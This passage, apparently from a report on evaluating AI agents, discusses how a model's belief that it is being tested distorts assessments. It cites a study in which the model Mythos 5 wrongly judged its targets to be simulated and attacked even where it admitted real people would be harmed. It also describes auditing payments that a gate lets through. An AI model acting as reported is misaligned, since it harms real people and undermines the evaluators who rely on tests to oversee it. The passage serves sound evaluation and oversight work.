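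An assessor can't simply multiply by five, because a model's belief that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated AISI's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This advice is sensible because a model that can mistake real people for simulated ones could make the same mistake in a customer's system.

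The proof about the payment gate still holds, because the gate treats the same request the same way in a test and in use. But pre-release tests may give a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent makes harmful payments that the gate permits, such as payments to a listed supplier for goods that never arrived. The developer therefore also has to measure the rate in real use, by having people audit a random sample of the payments that the gate let through.
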